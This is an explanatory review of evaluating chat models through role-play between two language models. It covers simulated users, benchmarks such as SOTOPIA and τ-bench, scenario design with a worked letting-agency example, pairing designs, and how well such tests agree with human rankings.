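# Role-play between two language models as a test of conversational quality, and how far it can be trusted

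## What the method is and where it came from

Role-play between two language models is a way to test how well chat models converse without recruiting people to talk to them. An evaluator writes a scenario, gives each of two models a part, lets them exchange messages, and has people or another model judge the transcript. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) sets one such conversation on a patio, where a man is selling an antique chair for $100. One model plays the buyer, whose private goal is to pay $80, and the other plays the seller, whose private goal is to get $90. They haggle for at most 20 turns, and then GPT-4 reads the transcript and marks each character from 0 to 10 on how far it reached its goal. A model's score is its average mark over many such conversations.

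The tested model is the one being evaluated, and the partner model is the one it talks to. (In the chair sale, each model is both.) Each model gets its instructions in a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation and that the other party does not see. A role prompt is a system prompt that tells the model who it is playing, what that person knows and what they want. Role prompts can be based on real conversations. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), a model reads a real exchange between a customer and a company's agent and drafts a prompt for each side, both beginning with the words "You are".

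After that, a program mostly just passes messages back and forth. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. At each turn, the model playing the user writes a message based on its private information, a description of how this user writes, and the conversation so far. The assistant replies based on its own information, the same history and the new message. When the conversation ends, a rater scores either the whole conversation or something it produced, such as a finished letter. The two sides must hold different information, because an assistant that had everything the user knows could finish the task at once, and there would be no conversation to judge.

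Each user message in a conversation depends on the assistant's earlier replies, as *KnowSim* (2026) points out, so a prepared list of questions, though simpler to put to every model, may not fit the conversation. For example, "thanks, and how long will delivery take?" makes no sense after the assistant has asked for the order number. Judging single replies is even worse, because one reply cannot show repetition. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot trained on film scripts. When told "you're weird", it answered "i'm sorry", which is passable on its own. In a live chat, the same bot answered a user's remark about feeling sad with "no", then apologised, added that it did not want to know, and apologised again.

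### Two forms

Most current tests pair an assistant with a simulated user, meaning a partner model told to behave like a human user. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a typical case, one prompted model plays a customer with a fixed goal, and another plays an assistant that can search, book, change and cancel things through software tools. Only the assistant gets a score. The simulated user is part of the test, like an actor who plays a patient in a clinical skills exam. The tested model can also be the one asking the questions. In *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), AI interviewers question simulated study participants about subjects such as weight management.

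In the other form, both models play human characters, as in the chair sale. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) applies this form to full-duplex models, which are spoken systems that can listen and talk at the same time. Two of these models are given a scenario and role prompts and talk to each other. The judge then answers "yes", "partly" or "no" to whether each model behaved as its own character. A model that takes over its partner's role gets a "no".

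The two forms support different conclusions. An assistant talking to a simulated user does the job it would do after release, so the main doubt is whether the simulated user resembles a person. When both models play characters, the tested model is pretending too. A high score then shows that it bargained well as an imaginary buyer, but we would need further evidence that it would be good company or helpful to a real person.

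### What counts as quality

Evaluators have defined "conversational quality" according to what their systems were for. For chitchat systems, which have no task to complete, they have mostly wanted to know whether people enjoy the conversation. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, had raters compare two speakers for engagingness, interestingness, humanness and knowledge. They settled on the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" for engagingness. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had people chat with a bot for at least three turns and then rate its overall quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

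Coherence matters more when one party leads the conversation. Ivey and colleagues score it from 1 to 4, by how logically an interviewer's questions follow from one another and move between topics. *SOTOPIA*, in which characters have private goals, includes goal completion and believability among its seven measures. Believability covers natural behaviour and consistency with the character's profile. Measures for customer service are closer to satisfaction. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked people who had just dealt with an automated agent about its efficiency, its human-likeness, the flow of the exchange and their willingness to use it again.

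An agent can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. For example, a curt agent may refund the right item but lose the customer. Two evaluations of "quality" can therefore rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

### From self-chat to simulated customers

User simulation is older than language models. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), early simulators for task-oriented dialogue followed hand-written rules. The simulated user had a goal and an agenda of pending actions, and the agenda determined its next move. This approach suits tasks like booking a table but is of little use for open conversation, which has no agenda to write down.

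For open conversation, researchers let a system talk to itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) gave one virtual agent an opening line from film subtitles, then passed replies back and forth between it and a second agent. They did this mainly for training, rewarding turns that were easy to answer, added something new and fitted what came before. They also measured how many turns the simulated conversations lasted. The older systems did badly. In one example, two agents began repeating "See you later" to each other and continued until the sample ended.

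Ghandeharioun and colleagues used self-chat, in which one model plays both sides, as a substitute for human ratings. They generated 100 conversations of ten turns for each chatbot and computed simple measures on them: the sentiment of each message, its similarity in meaning to the previous one, and the number of questions. For each chatbot, a linear formula combined these measures into a predicted quality score, with weights fitted only to people's ratings of the other chatbots. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at above 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a strong result for 2019, though it rests on a small set of related systems.

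Li, Weston and Roller had each model talk to itself instead of to a person, then showed human raters these self-chats from two models side by side. The rankings were much the same as with human conversations, except for one model that broke down when it talked to itself. *ACUTE-EVAL* therefore recommends self-chat for early experiments. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used self-chat to guide some design choices and conversations with people for the final comparison.

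Self-chat leaves little room for differences of knowledge or interest between the speakers. *SOTOPIA* introduced both in 2023, with 40 invented characters, 90 scenarios and goals that each speaker keeps hidden from the other. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used a simulated customer to test agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as talk. Much of the later work on simulated users builds on this benchmark.

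τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights. The customer, whom GPT-4 played in the original version, has a role prompt and the conversation, and sees none of the agent's tool calls. In one task the role prompt makes the customer Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

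A fixed rule compares the final database with the single correct state, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else, and searches the agent's messages for two figures, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. How it handled the customer's mood does not affect the score. This scheme works only if the role prompt permits exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each task, read the conversation, rewrote the prompt, and repeated this until they could find no ambiguity. They concede that an agent can score 1 and still have behaved badly, for instance by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm. τ-bench measures whether the agent completed the task through conversation, which is narrower than most of the meanings of quality above.

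The benchmark also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* trials, averaged over tasks. An agent that solves a task in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved 61 per cent of the shop tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25 per cent. Simulation suits this measure because a simulated customer can make the same complaint eight times in slightly different words.

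By 2025 simulated users were common enough that researchers began replacing them with people to see what changed. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which crowdworkers worked on mathematics problems or drafted documents with one of nine models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave τ-bench shop tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. Both τ-bench studies concluded that an agent's results with simulated customers don't accurately show how well it does with real ones. In the newest of these studies, however, Ivey and colleagues compared 450 human interviewees with simulated ones and found an average correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of results.

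### What it saves

The main argument for the method is that it costs less than using people. Dou and colleagues give the cost per conversation for people and for several versions of their simulated user, from one given only a bare instruction to one given a detailed user profile.

| Task | With a person | With a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring | $5.33 | $0.02 to $0.09 |
| Document creation | $6.50 | $0.05 to $0.17 |

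The human figures reflect workers' pay of $20 an hour and conversations that took more than 20 minutes. The difference in cost determines how many models an evaluator can afford to compare. Dou and colleagues later tested 18 assistants on 50 mathematics problems each, a total of 900 conversations. At the prices in the table, these would cost about $4,800 with people and $81 with the most expensive simulated user. The saving is smaller if people still read and judge the transcripts, as they did in *ACUTE-EVAL*.

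Repeatability is the other attraction. A research group that tests a new model a year later cannot bring back the same crowdworkers in the same state of mind, so its human scores are hard to compare with the old ones. A simulated user can bring the same problem and profile to every assistant, as long as the model behind it is still available.

### Reliability and validity

A cheap conversation is useful only if its score says something about conversations with people, and the vocabulary for discussing that comes from psychological testing. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. If one rater of the chair sale gives the buyer 8 out of 10 and another gives 3, the mark is unreliable. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, adds agreement over time and between versions of the same test. (Yao and colleagues use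 "reliability" for pass^k, but that is a property of the agent, and the word here describes the measurement.)

Validity is how far a score measures what evaluators say it measures. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity. If a simulated customer never loses patience, for example, an agent might get nearly the same score on every run, but that score might always be too high.

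Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, illustrate it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire. In 1982 a reviewer compared its items with the nine criteria for depression then in the psychiatric manual. The questionnaire covered six well and two in part, and left out agitation. For role-play, content validity means that the simulated conversations resemble the real ones they represent. A customer-service test in which every customer gives the order number in the first message has poor content validity, because real customers mislay the number, mistype it or have to look for it.

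Criterion validity is how well a test's results agree with an outside standard. For the questionnaire, that standard could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis. For role-play, it is the result from real users. Researchers could rank ten assistants by their scores with simulated users, rank the same ten by how they do with real people, and compare the two rankings. The standard can also be a later outcome. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes this predictive version, for AI agents, as whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

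Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, observe that evaluators who check simulated-user methods at all often check only whether the results agree with those from human users, not whether the conversations resemble human ones. Resemblance matters even to an evaluator who only wants a correct ranking. Alaa and colleagues illustrate why with a questionnaire weighted towards sleep and appetite, which could predict outcomes related to depression but still measure depression poorly because it misses low mood. Likewise, a ranking can match the human one for the ten assistants in the comparison but be wrong about an eleventh that performs very badly whenever a user gets annoyed, if the simulated users never get annoyed.

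## Writing the scenario and the two roles

Before two models can talk, an evaluator has to decide which character each will play and what that character wants and knows. The simplest scenario has a setting that both characters know about, such as the patio with the chair for sale, and a private goal for each. Most scenarios add a background for each character, a relationship between them, some facts that only one of them knows, and a manner of speaking. The evaluator also limits the number of turns, because two models may otherwise never stop.

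### The parts of a scenario

SOTOPIA has nearly all of these parts, and Zhou and colleagues keep them separate so that they can be recombined. Its 40 characters are aged 21 to 63. Each has a name, an occupation, personality traits, moral values and a way of making decisions, plus a fact that other people know and a secret. One character, Donovan Reeves, is a 27-year-old software developer who is outgoing but moody and secretly releases classified government information online. The profiles don't include a manner of speaking, so the model has to infer one from the personality.

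The two characters have one of five relationships, which determines how much of the other's profile each model sees. Family, friends and romantic partners see everything except secrets. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public fact, and strangers see nothing. The relationship also limits who can appear in a scenario; for example, only relatives can appear in a family dinner.

Zhou and colleagues cast five pairs of characters in each of 90 scenarios, which makes 450 tasks. Repeating a scenario with different characters is useful because the best way to reach a goal depends on who the other person is. In one of their examples, someone wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. If the partner values conformity, an appeal to good manners might work. If the partner is caring, it might be better to say that the texting hurts. A model that always took the same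 approach would do well with some pairs and badly with others.

At each turn a character can speak, make a gesture, do something physical (such as call 911), do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. The limit is 20 because people could normally finish most of the tasks in that many turns. Work with an AI agent can take much longer. In the 16,000 real sessions behind *PersonaForge* (2026), those with more than one user message averaged about 26 messages from the user alone. A 20-turn limit gives each side ten turns, which is enough to negotiate the price of a chair but would cut off a lot of that work.

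*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives the simulated user a persona, a hidden goal and an objective for particular turns. Every tested model then faces the same challenges in the same order, although the simulated user adapts its wording to the model's replies. But the simulated user may pursue an objective when a person would have dropped the subject.

*LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024) describes the simulated user's background with five features: age group, gender, race, education and whether the user is a native English speaker. The simulated user is given these features and a goal, while the assistant is given only a standard instruction to be helpful and honest. With one partner model, adding all five features raised the proportion of distinct words in the simulated users' messages from 0.28 to 0.61. The added variety helps if the simulated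 users would otherwise sound alike, but it doesn't show that a simulated 60-year-old writes like a real one.

### What each side knows

Dou and colleagues express the division of knowledge between a simulated user and an assistant in two formulas, one for each message in turn *t*:

yᵤᵗ ~ πᵤ( · | Iᵤ, Sᵤ, Hₜ₋₁)

yₐᵗ ~ πₐ( · | Iₐ, Hₜ₋₁, yᵤᵗ)

Here π is a model, *y* is a message, and the small letters *u* and *a* stand for user and assistant. The sign ~ means "is drawn from". A language model gives every possible message a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same scenario can produce a different conversation each time. The dot stands for the message the model is about to write. The bar means "given", and everything after it is the model's input.

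The model playing the user writes each message from the user's information Iᵤ, their message style Sᵤ and the conversation history Hₜ₋₁. The information might be the mathematics problem they are stuck on or the person they want to email. The style might be short messages with no capital letters. The history is everything both sides have said up to the end of the previous turn. The assistant has the same history, the user's new message yᵤᵗ, and its own information Iₐ, which might be a company's refund policy. If both models play human characters, each needs its own information and style.

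Iᵤ appears only in the first formula, so the assistant can't finish the task at once. It has to learn about the user from the messages, and the test measures in large part how well it does this. Dou and colleagues add that the user shouldn't reveal all of Iᵤ at the start, because real users explain themselves bit by bit and often work out what they want as they go. *PersonaForge* likewise reports that users in its real sessions rarely gave a complete specification at the start.

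Two models with separate prompts can still share knowledge from their training. In early experiments for *GlossoGen* (2026), two models were meant to exchange information to save a patient, as an emergency medic and a doctor would, but they relied on their own medical knowledge and didn't need to communicate. *GlossoGen* therefore replaced the patient with a cube-shaped alien called the Veyru, whose symptoms no model could have read about. A scenario about a real airline carries a similar risk, since the tested model may already have seen the airline's baggage rules.

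### One writer or two

An evaluator could avoid running two models by giving one model both characters and both goals and asking it to write the whole conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured what difference this makes. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral separately, using SOTOPIA's characters and scenarios in three versions. In the first, two copies of the model played one character each and could not see each other's goals. In the second, each copy could also see the other character's goal and secrets. In the third, a single copy wrote the whole script. Each model produced 450 conversations per version, and GPT-4 scored goal completion out of 10, as in SOTOPIA.

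| Version | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, goals hidden | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two copies, goals and secrets visible | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One copy writes everything | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Visible goals account for about a third of the difference between the first and third versions for GPT-3.5 and nearly nine tenths of it for Mixtral. The rest comes from having a single writer.

Two of the tasks show why the scripts score higher. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common, and each has a list of friends with their hobbies and employers. The single writer can see both lists. In one script, Donovan almost immediately asks whether the other man knows Jacob, the one person on both lists. The scripts first mentioned the mutual friend at 0.13 on average, compared with 0.39 when two copies talked, where 0 is the start of the conversation and 1 is the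 end.

The other task is a sale like that of the chair. The scripts ended in a deal 94 per cent of the time, but the conversations between two copies did so only 30 per cent of the time. Letting the copies see each other's target price didn't help much here, so hidden information can't be the whole explanation. When one model writes both sides, it seems to steer them towards agreement. But a buyer who walks away from a bad price may be bargaining well, and an evaluator who used scripts would hardly ever see this.

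Zhou, Su and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn any skill from the scripts. They trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of them and put it in conversations with hidden goals again. It closed 93 per cent of its sales, apparently because it had learned to be agreeable, but it barely improved at finding the mutual friend. In one example it opened by asking a stranger "do you know Chris?" and, when he said no, tried another name. Opening with a name had worked in the scripts only because the writer already had the right one.

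Both models date from 2023, so the gap may be a different size now. The separation was also incomplete, at least in the example prompt that Zhou, Su and colleagues published for the hidden version. That prompt hides the other man's goal and list of friends but includes his secret, although the two men are strangers. If the experiment used the prompt as printed, the real effect of hiding information could be larger than the table shows.

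A script is the wrong thing to score when comparing models as speakers, because the same model writes both the buyer's and the seller's lines. The buyer's score is therefore no evidence of how the model would bargain with anyone else. Zhou, Su and colleagues ask researchers to report whether they used a script. They had to check this for *Generative Agents*, a well-known simulation from 2023, by reading its code, and they found that an early version worked much like a script.

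Scripts may still be useful as training data, where it matters which method sounds more human. De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, compared two methods using 100 anonymous job histories. In the single-prompt method, a model writes the complete interview from one prompt. In the dual-prompt method, the interviewer and the candidate have separate prompts and exchange messages. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each wrote interviews by both methods, then read the interviews in pairs and picked the one that seemed less likely to have been written by an AI, with ties allowed.

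The dual-prompt interviews won more often regardless of which model wrote them or which judged them. When GPT-4o judged its own interviews against the rest, the dual-prompt ones won 49 per cent of their comparisons and the single-prompt ones won 18 per cent. When Llama 3.3 did the same, the figures were 81 and 8 per cent. The dual-prompt method used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies charge for), mainly because the program resends the whole conversation at every turn.

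Zhou, Su and colleagues had found the opposite. Their raters, nine graduate students, thought the scripts much more natural than the conversations between two copies, which were wordy and repetitive. The difference could be due to the raters, since De Baer and colleagues used no humans to rate conversations and cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 agreed with people only about 66 per cent of the time. Newer models or different prompts could also explain it, because De Baer and colleagues told their interviewer to sound human and not to say too much at once. Training on scripts at least partly fixed the wordiness. GPT-3.5 then wrote about 15 words per turn, and the raters no longer showed a statistically significant preference for the scripts.

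It is more or less settled that tests should use two prompts. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not script the full dialogue in one pass". Its user model has to reveal its information across turns, and its agent model has to ask for whatever is missing.

### A complete scenario

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model would handle tenants' problems for a letting agency. The tested model plays the agent and the partner model plays a tenant. Both prompts begin with the same setting:

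> It is a Tuesday evening in January. A tenant is using the online chat of Harbour Lettings, the agency that manages her flat. Her boiler has broken down.

The tenant's role prompt continues:

> You are Priya Nair, a 34-year-old nurse. You live at Flat 6, 18 Mill Road, with your two-year-old son. The boiler stopped on Sunday night and its display shows the code E119. You work nights and sleep until 3 pm, so an engineer can only come after that. You want a repair by Thursday and £60 off this month's rent. You would settle for £30, but don't say so. You are tired, and you write short messages with no greeting. Give a fact only when the agent asks for it or when it affects your answer. If the agent asks for something that isn't written here, say you don't know. Leave when you have a repair time and a discount, or when you are sure you won't get them.

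The agent's role prompt continues:

> You are the agent on the Harbour Lettings chat. You need the fault code before you can book an engineer. The free appointments are Wednesday at 10 am, Wednesday at 4 pm and Friday at 4 pm. The Wednesday appointments are only for homes with a child under five or a person over 70. You can take up to £20 off the rent for each full day without heating. Don't reveal this limit. Keep the discount as low as you can without losing the tenant's goodwill.

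The program stops the conversation after ten messages from each side.

To do well, the agent has to ask for the fault code, ask whether a small child or an elderly person lives in the flat, and find out that mornings are impossible. That leaves Wednesday at 4 pm. The flat has had no heating for two full days, Monday and Tuesday, so the agent can offer up to £40, and Priya will take anything from £30. Neither side knows at the start that a deal is possible. An agent that doesn't ask about children will offer Friday, which is too late. Priya might then protest that she has a toddler, or she might give up, since she doesn't know that a toddler makes any difference.

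Changing one line of Priya's prompt would turn the scenario from a test of conversation into mostly a test of reading. If "Give a fact only when the agent asks for it or when it affects your answer" became "Give every detail in your first message", she would open with the fault code, the toddler, her sleeping hours and the deadline. The agent would only have to compare these with three appointments, so a model that would never have asked about children would book the right one. If the partner model took "every detail" literally, it would also reveal the £30, leaving nothing to bargain over.

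In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how much this kind of change matters. They took tasks such as writing code or solving word problems and cut each instruction into pieces. In one problem, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the cut version, a simulated user first asks how long before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives at most one further fact per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39 per cent lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Rewording doesn't explain the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95 per cent of their original score.

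The ranking of the models can change too. On the coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 88 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 78 when each received the full instruction, but GPT-4o scored 61 and Claude 66 when the details came one at a time. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may handle this better. An evaluator comparing models on conversation still has to decide how the user gives out information, and should report that decision with the scores.

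The instruction that Priya say when she doesn't know something is just as important. An agent might well ask for her tenancy number, which isn't in the prompt. Without that instruction, the partner model could make one up, and the tested model would then be dealing with a tenancy that doesn't exist. *ARGUS* (2026) sets rules for checking simulated customers against their scenarios. A customer fails by inventing an order number or address, mixing up the details of two items, or agreeing to an email address that the agent has guessed. A customer also fails by refusing to give a known fact when the agent asks for it. These rules apply even if the agent is incompetent.

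### Where scenarios come from

Writing a scenario by hand, like the invented one about Priya, gives the evaluator the most control. The evaluator knows the right appointment and can check that a deal is possible. But the method is slow and limited to what the writer thinks of. Tamoyan and colleagues wrote ten goals, all in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Someone who designs a task to have a solution will also tend to leave out users who don't quite know what they want.

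Models can write scenarios much faster than people can. For 60 of SOTOPIA's scenarios, Zhou and colleagues took short descriptions of social situations from existing datasets and had GPT-4 develop them, to cover enough kinds of interaction. For the other 30, they filled templates with data from earlier bargaining and mutual-friend tasks, and these needed little editing. They checked every scenario by hand and discarded 10 per cent. They also removed overly specific hints about tactics. For example, a prompt could mention offering a financial benefit, but not buying someone a bubble tea.

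For the first 60 scenarios, GPT-4 had instructions to find a point on which the two sides might disagree at first. This gives the characters something to talk about, but it makes disagreement more common than it is in ordinary life. Zhou, Su and colleagues note that the collection has no scenarios in which people cook or assemble furniture together, which are purely cooperative activities that depend on sharing information. The plausibility checks probably removed some oddities that real conversations have.

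Real logs seem to solve this problem only partly. Somebody actually wanted the thing in the scenario, but the logs don't include anything the user never typed, such as why they needed a job. Liu and colleagues reduce each logged conversation to a line about the user's main task, such as creating a résumé for an accounts assistant position. They keep only conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one coherent task, which excludes people who asked a quick question or jumped between subjects.

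A more serious problem arises when the scenario describes how the original conversation went. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this look-ahead bias. Suppose a log shows a customer getting angry while booking a flight, and the evaluator writes a scenario about "a frustrated user booking a flight". The customer may have been angry only because the old assistant was useless, but the simulated customer will be angry with a new assistant however good it is.

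They illustrate the effect with a shop assistant that can recommend either of two products. Customers buy 80 per cent of the time when it recommends the first and 20 per cent of the time when it recommends the second. The old assistant recommended each half the time, so half of customers bought. An evaluator labels every log "bought" or "left" and creates simulated customers to match. A new assistant then recommends only the first product. Real customers would buy 80 per cent of the time, but half of the simulated ones have instructions to leave, so the measured rate stays at 50 per cent.

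Tennenholtz and colleagues also compared simulated users with real ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. Some of the simulated users were ordinary models with a prompt, and others were models the researchers had trained on real users' messages. Where the researchers used a scenario, it summarised an entire real conversation.

| User | Turns per conversation | Highly detailed requests | Step-by-step refinement |
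|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Prompted, with scenario | 8.62 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Prompted, with scenario and a length limit | 4.45 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Trained, no scenario | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained, with scenario | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% |

The two trained models give the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in the scenario. Adding it doubled the length of the conversation and the share of highly detailed requests. A summary of the whole conversation includes requirements that the real user only thought of later, and the simulated user can state them all at the beginning. This has the same effect as Priya's changed line, though here nobody intended it. The prompted model behaved even less like real people, perhaps because chat models tend to spell everything out anyway. A length limit fixed the number of turns but hardly changed the rest.

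Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend limiting the scenario to facts about the user that were true before the conversation began and rules for how the user reacts. For Priya, "you become angry with the agent" would be a bad line because it would make her angry with a good agent too. A better line would be "You have little patience, and you get annoyed if you have to repeat yourself." An evaluator can then no longer guarantee an angry tenant in every run, but whether she gets angry depends on the agent.

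## Choosing who talks to whom, and computing the ranking

After writing the scenarios, an evaluator has to decide which models to pair. A model playing the letting agent will book Priya's repair more easily if the model playing Priya gives clear answers, so part of the agent's score depends on its partner. Psychologists have the same problem when they watch children play. *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* explains that some children provoke more anger than others, so a child's anger score depends on which playmates the child happened to meet. Psychologists call this a partner effect, and in a role-play test it is the part of a model's score that comes from whom it talked to.

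### Four ways to pair models

Self-chat is the simplest design, since each model is its own partner. Ten models need only ten pairings.

In a round robin, every tested model talks to every other. *Spot The Bot* (2020) used one to find the chatbot that best imitated people. Crowdworkers read conversations between two chatbots, mixed with some between two humans, and marked each speaker as human, bot or unsure. The chatbot they most often took for a human won. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 435 for 30, and a newcomer has to talk to every model already in the competition. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament in which coding agents solve tasks set by their opponents, reduces the number of matches a newcomer needs. A newcomer to a field of *M* agents plays log₂ *M* of them, rounded up, plus one, which is six matches in a field of 30.

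*Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Kishinami and colleagues, 2022) proposed a fixed panel instead. The evaluator picks a set of partner models that are not in the competition, and every tested model talks to all of them. The method is called "bipartite play" because every conversation pairs a tested model with a panel model. A company can run an unreleased model against the panel and publish a score that others can compare with their own. In a round robin, the company would have to let everyone else's models talk to its model.

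τ-bench tests agents with one fixed simulated user. This takes as little compute as self-chat, but the result depends heavily on that user. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) therefore treats the simulated user as part of the measuring instrument, and says evaluators should validate it before using its conversations to judge an agent.

### How well the designs match human rankings

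Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ChatMatch*, ran a round robin between seven chatbots, including Blender Bot and DialoGPT. Each pair talked twice, with each chatbot starting once, for a total of 42 conversations. In each conversation, both chatbots sent 100 messages. A program compared the two speakers on seven qualities, such as fluency, repetition and how many questions they asked, and gave the better speaker on each quality a point. The tournament took about three minutes and involved no people.

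For the human ranking, four judges chatted with each bot for at least 20 exchanges. Yang and colleagues compared the two rankings by Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The correlation was 0.81, meaning that the tournament and the judges agreed on 19 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven chatbots. When the program applied the same measures to self-chats, the correlation was 0.24. The two rankings then agreed on only 13 pairs, which is little better than guessing.

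The program counted a contradiction when a chatbot answered the same question in two different ways. It found an average of 7.1 contradictions in conversations between different chatbots but only 0.14 in self-chats, where both sides tended to talk about the same things. Because the self-chat count was almost always zero, it couldn't separate good chatbots from bad ones. The measures also did badly on the judges' own conversations, with a correlation of 0.29. People had kept changing the subject to get through the task faster, so there was little chance to see whether a chatbot remembered anything.

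The figure of 0.81 is probably too high, because Yang and colleagues tried several opening lines, conversation lengths and ranking rules on the same seven chatbots and used the ones that agreed best with the judges. Opening with a greeting instead of a question reduced the correlation to 0.62. So did counting points as in a football league instead of using TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each player's ability and updates the estimate after every game. They also repeated the tournament with every group of four from the seven. The average correlation was 0.73, but in one group it was zero, and the method worked least well on chatbots of similar quality.

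Sato and colleagues compared three of the designs. They tested 11 chatbots in self-chat, in a round robin, and against a panel of 24 others. Each conversation began with two prepared lines and continued for five exchanges. They scored each message by calculating how likely a larger chatbot was to respond with one of a list of negative replies. They then compared each design's ranking of the 11 chatbots with a ranking from human raters, who had read 50 conversations between each chatbot and a person. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

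| Design | Pairings | Conversations per pairing | Specific replies | Sensible replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-chat | 11 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Round robin | 110 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Fixed panel | 264 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The panel did as well as the round robin, although the chatbots under test never talked to each other. The panel needed more than twice as many conversations, but they were short and involved no people. The round robin has 110 pairings because Sato and colleagues counted each pair once for each chatbot under test.

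Self-chat did far better here than in *ChatMatch*, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues had also got good results from it. The difference from *ChatMatch* is most likely due to the scoring. Yang and colleagues used a program to look for faults that show up when two different speakers talk for a long time, whereas Sato and colleagues scored each message in a short chat. With only 11 chatbots, the gap between 0.77 and 0.85 could also come from a few of them changing places in the ranking. All of these chatbots are much weaker than current models, so the exact correlations may not carry over.

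An evaluator can rig a round robin by choosing which chatbots enter. Chatbots repeat themselves more when they talk to a very similar chatbot, and Sato and colleagues' scoring penalises repetition. An evaluator who wants a favourite to beat a rival can therefore enter two chatbots that closely resemble the rival. In a field of four, two of the rival's three partners are then near-copies of itself.

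They tried this with DialoGPT as the rival and ten other chatbots taking turns as the favourite. Four of the ten scored below DialoGPT on specificity in the fair tournament, but only two did in the rigged one. With Blender as the rival, the number fell from nine to seven. No favourite that had been ahead fell behind in either test. Every conversation in the rigged tournaments was genuine, so nothing in the transcripts would reveal the rigging.

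A fixed panel prevents this as long as the evaluator can't choose the panel to favour a particular model. If the panel is published, though, a developer could train a model on conversations with those partners.

### Separating the model from its partner

Psychologists analyse round robins with the social relations model, which Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, applied to families whose members rated the support they got from each other. The same equation works for language models:

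sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is model *i*'s score when its partner is model *j*, and μ is the average of all scores. The model effect aᵢ is how much better or worse than average model *i* does regardless of its partner. The partner effect bⱼ is how much model *j* raises or lowers its partners' scores. The interaction cᵢⱼ is the effect specific to the pair; for example, a long-winded assistant may do badly with an impatient user in particular. The term eᵢⱼ is random error, since the same pair would get a slightly different score on another run. The model effects add up to zero, and so do the partner effects.

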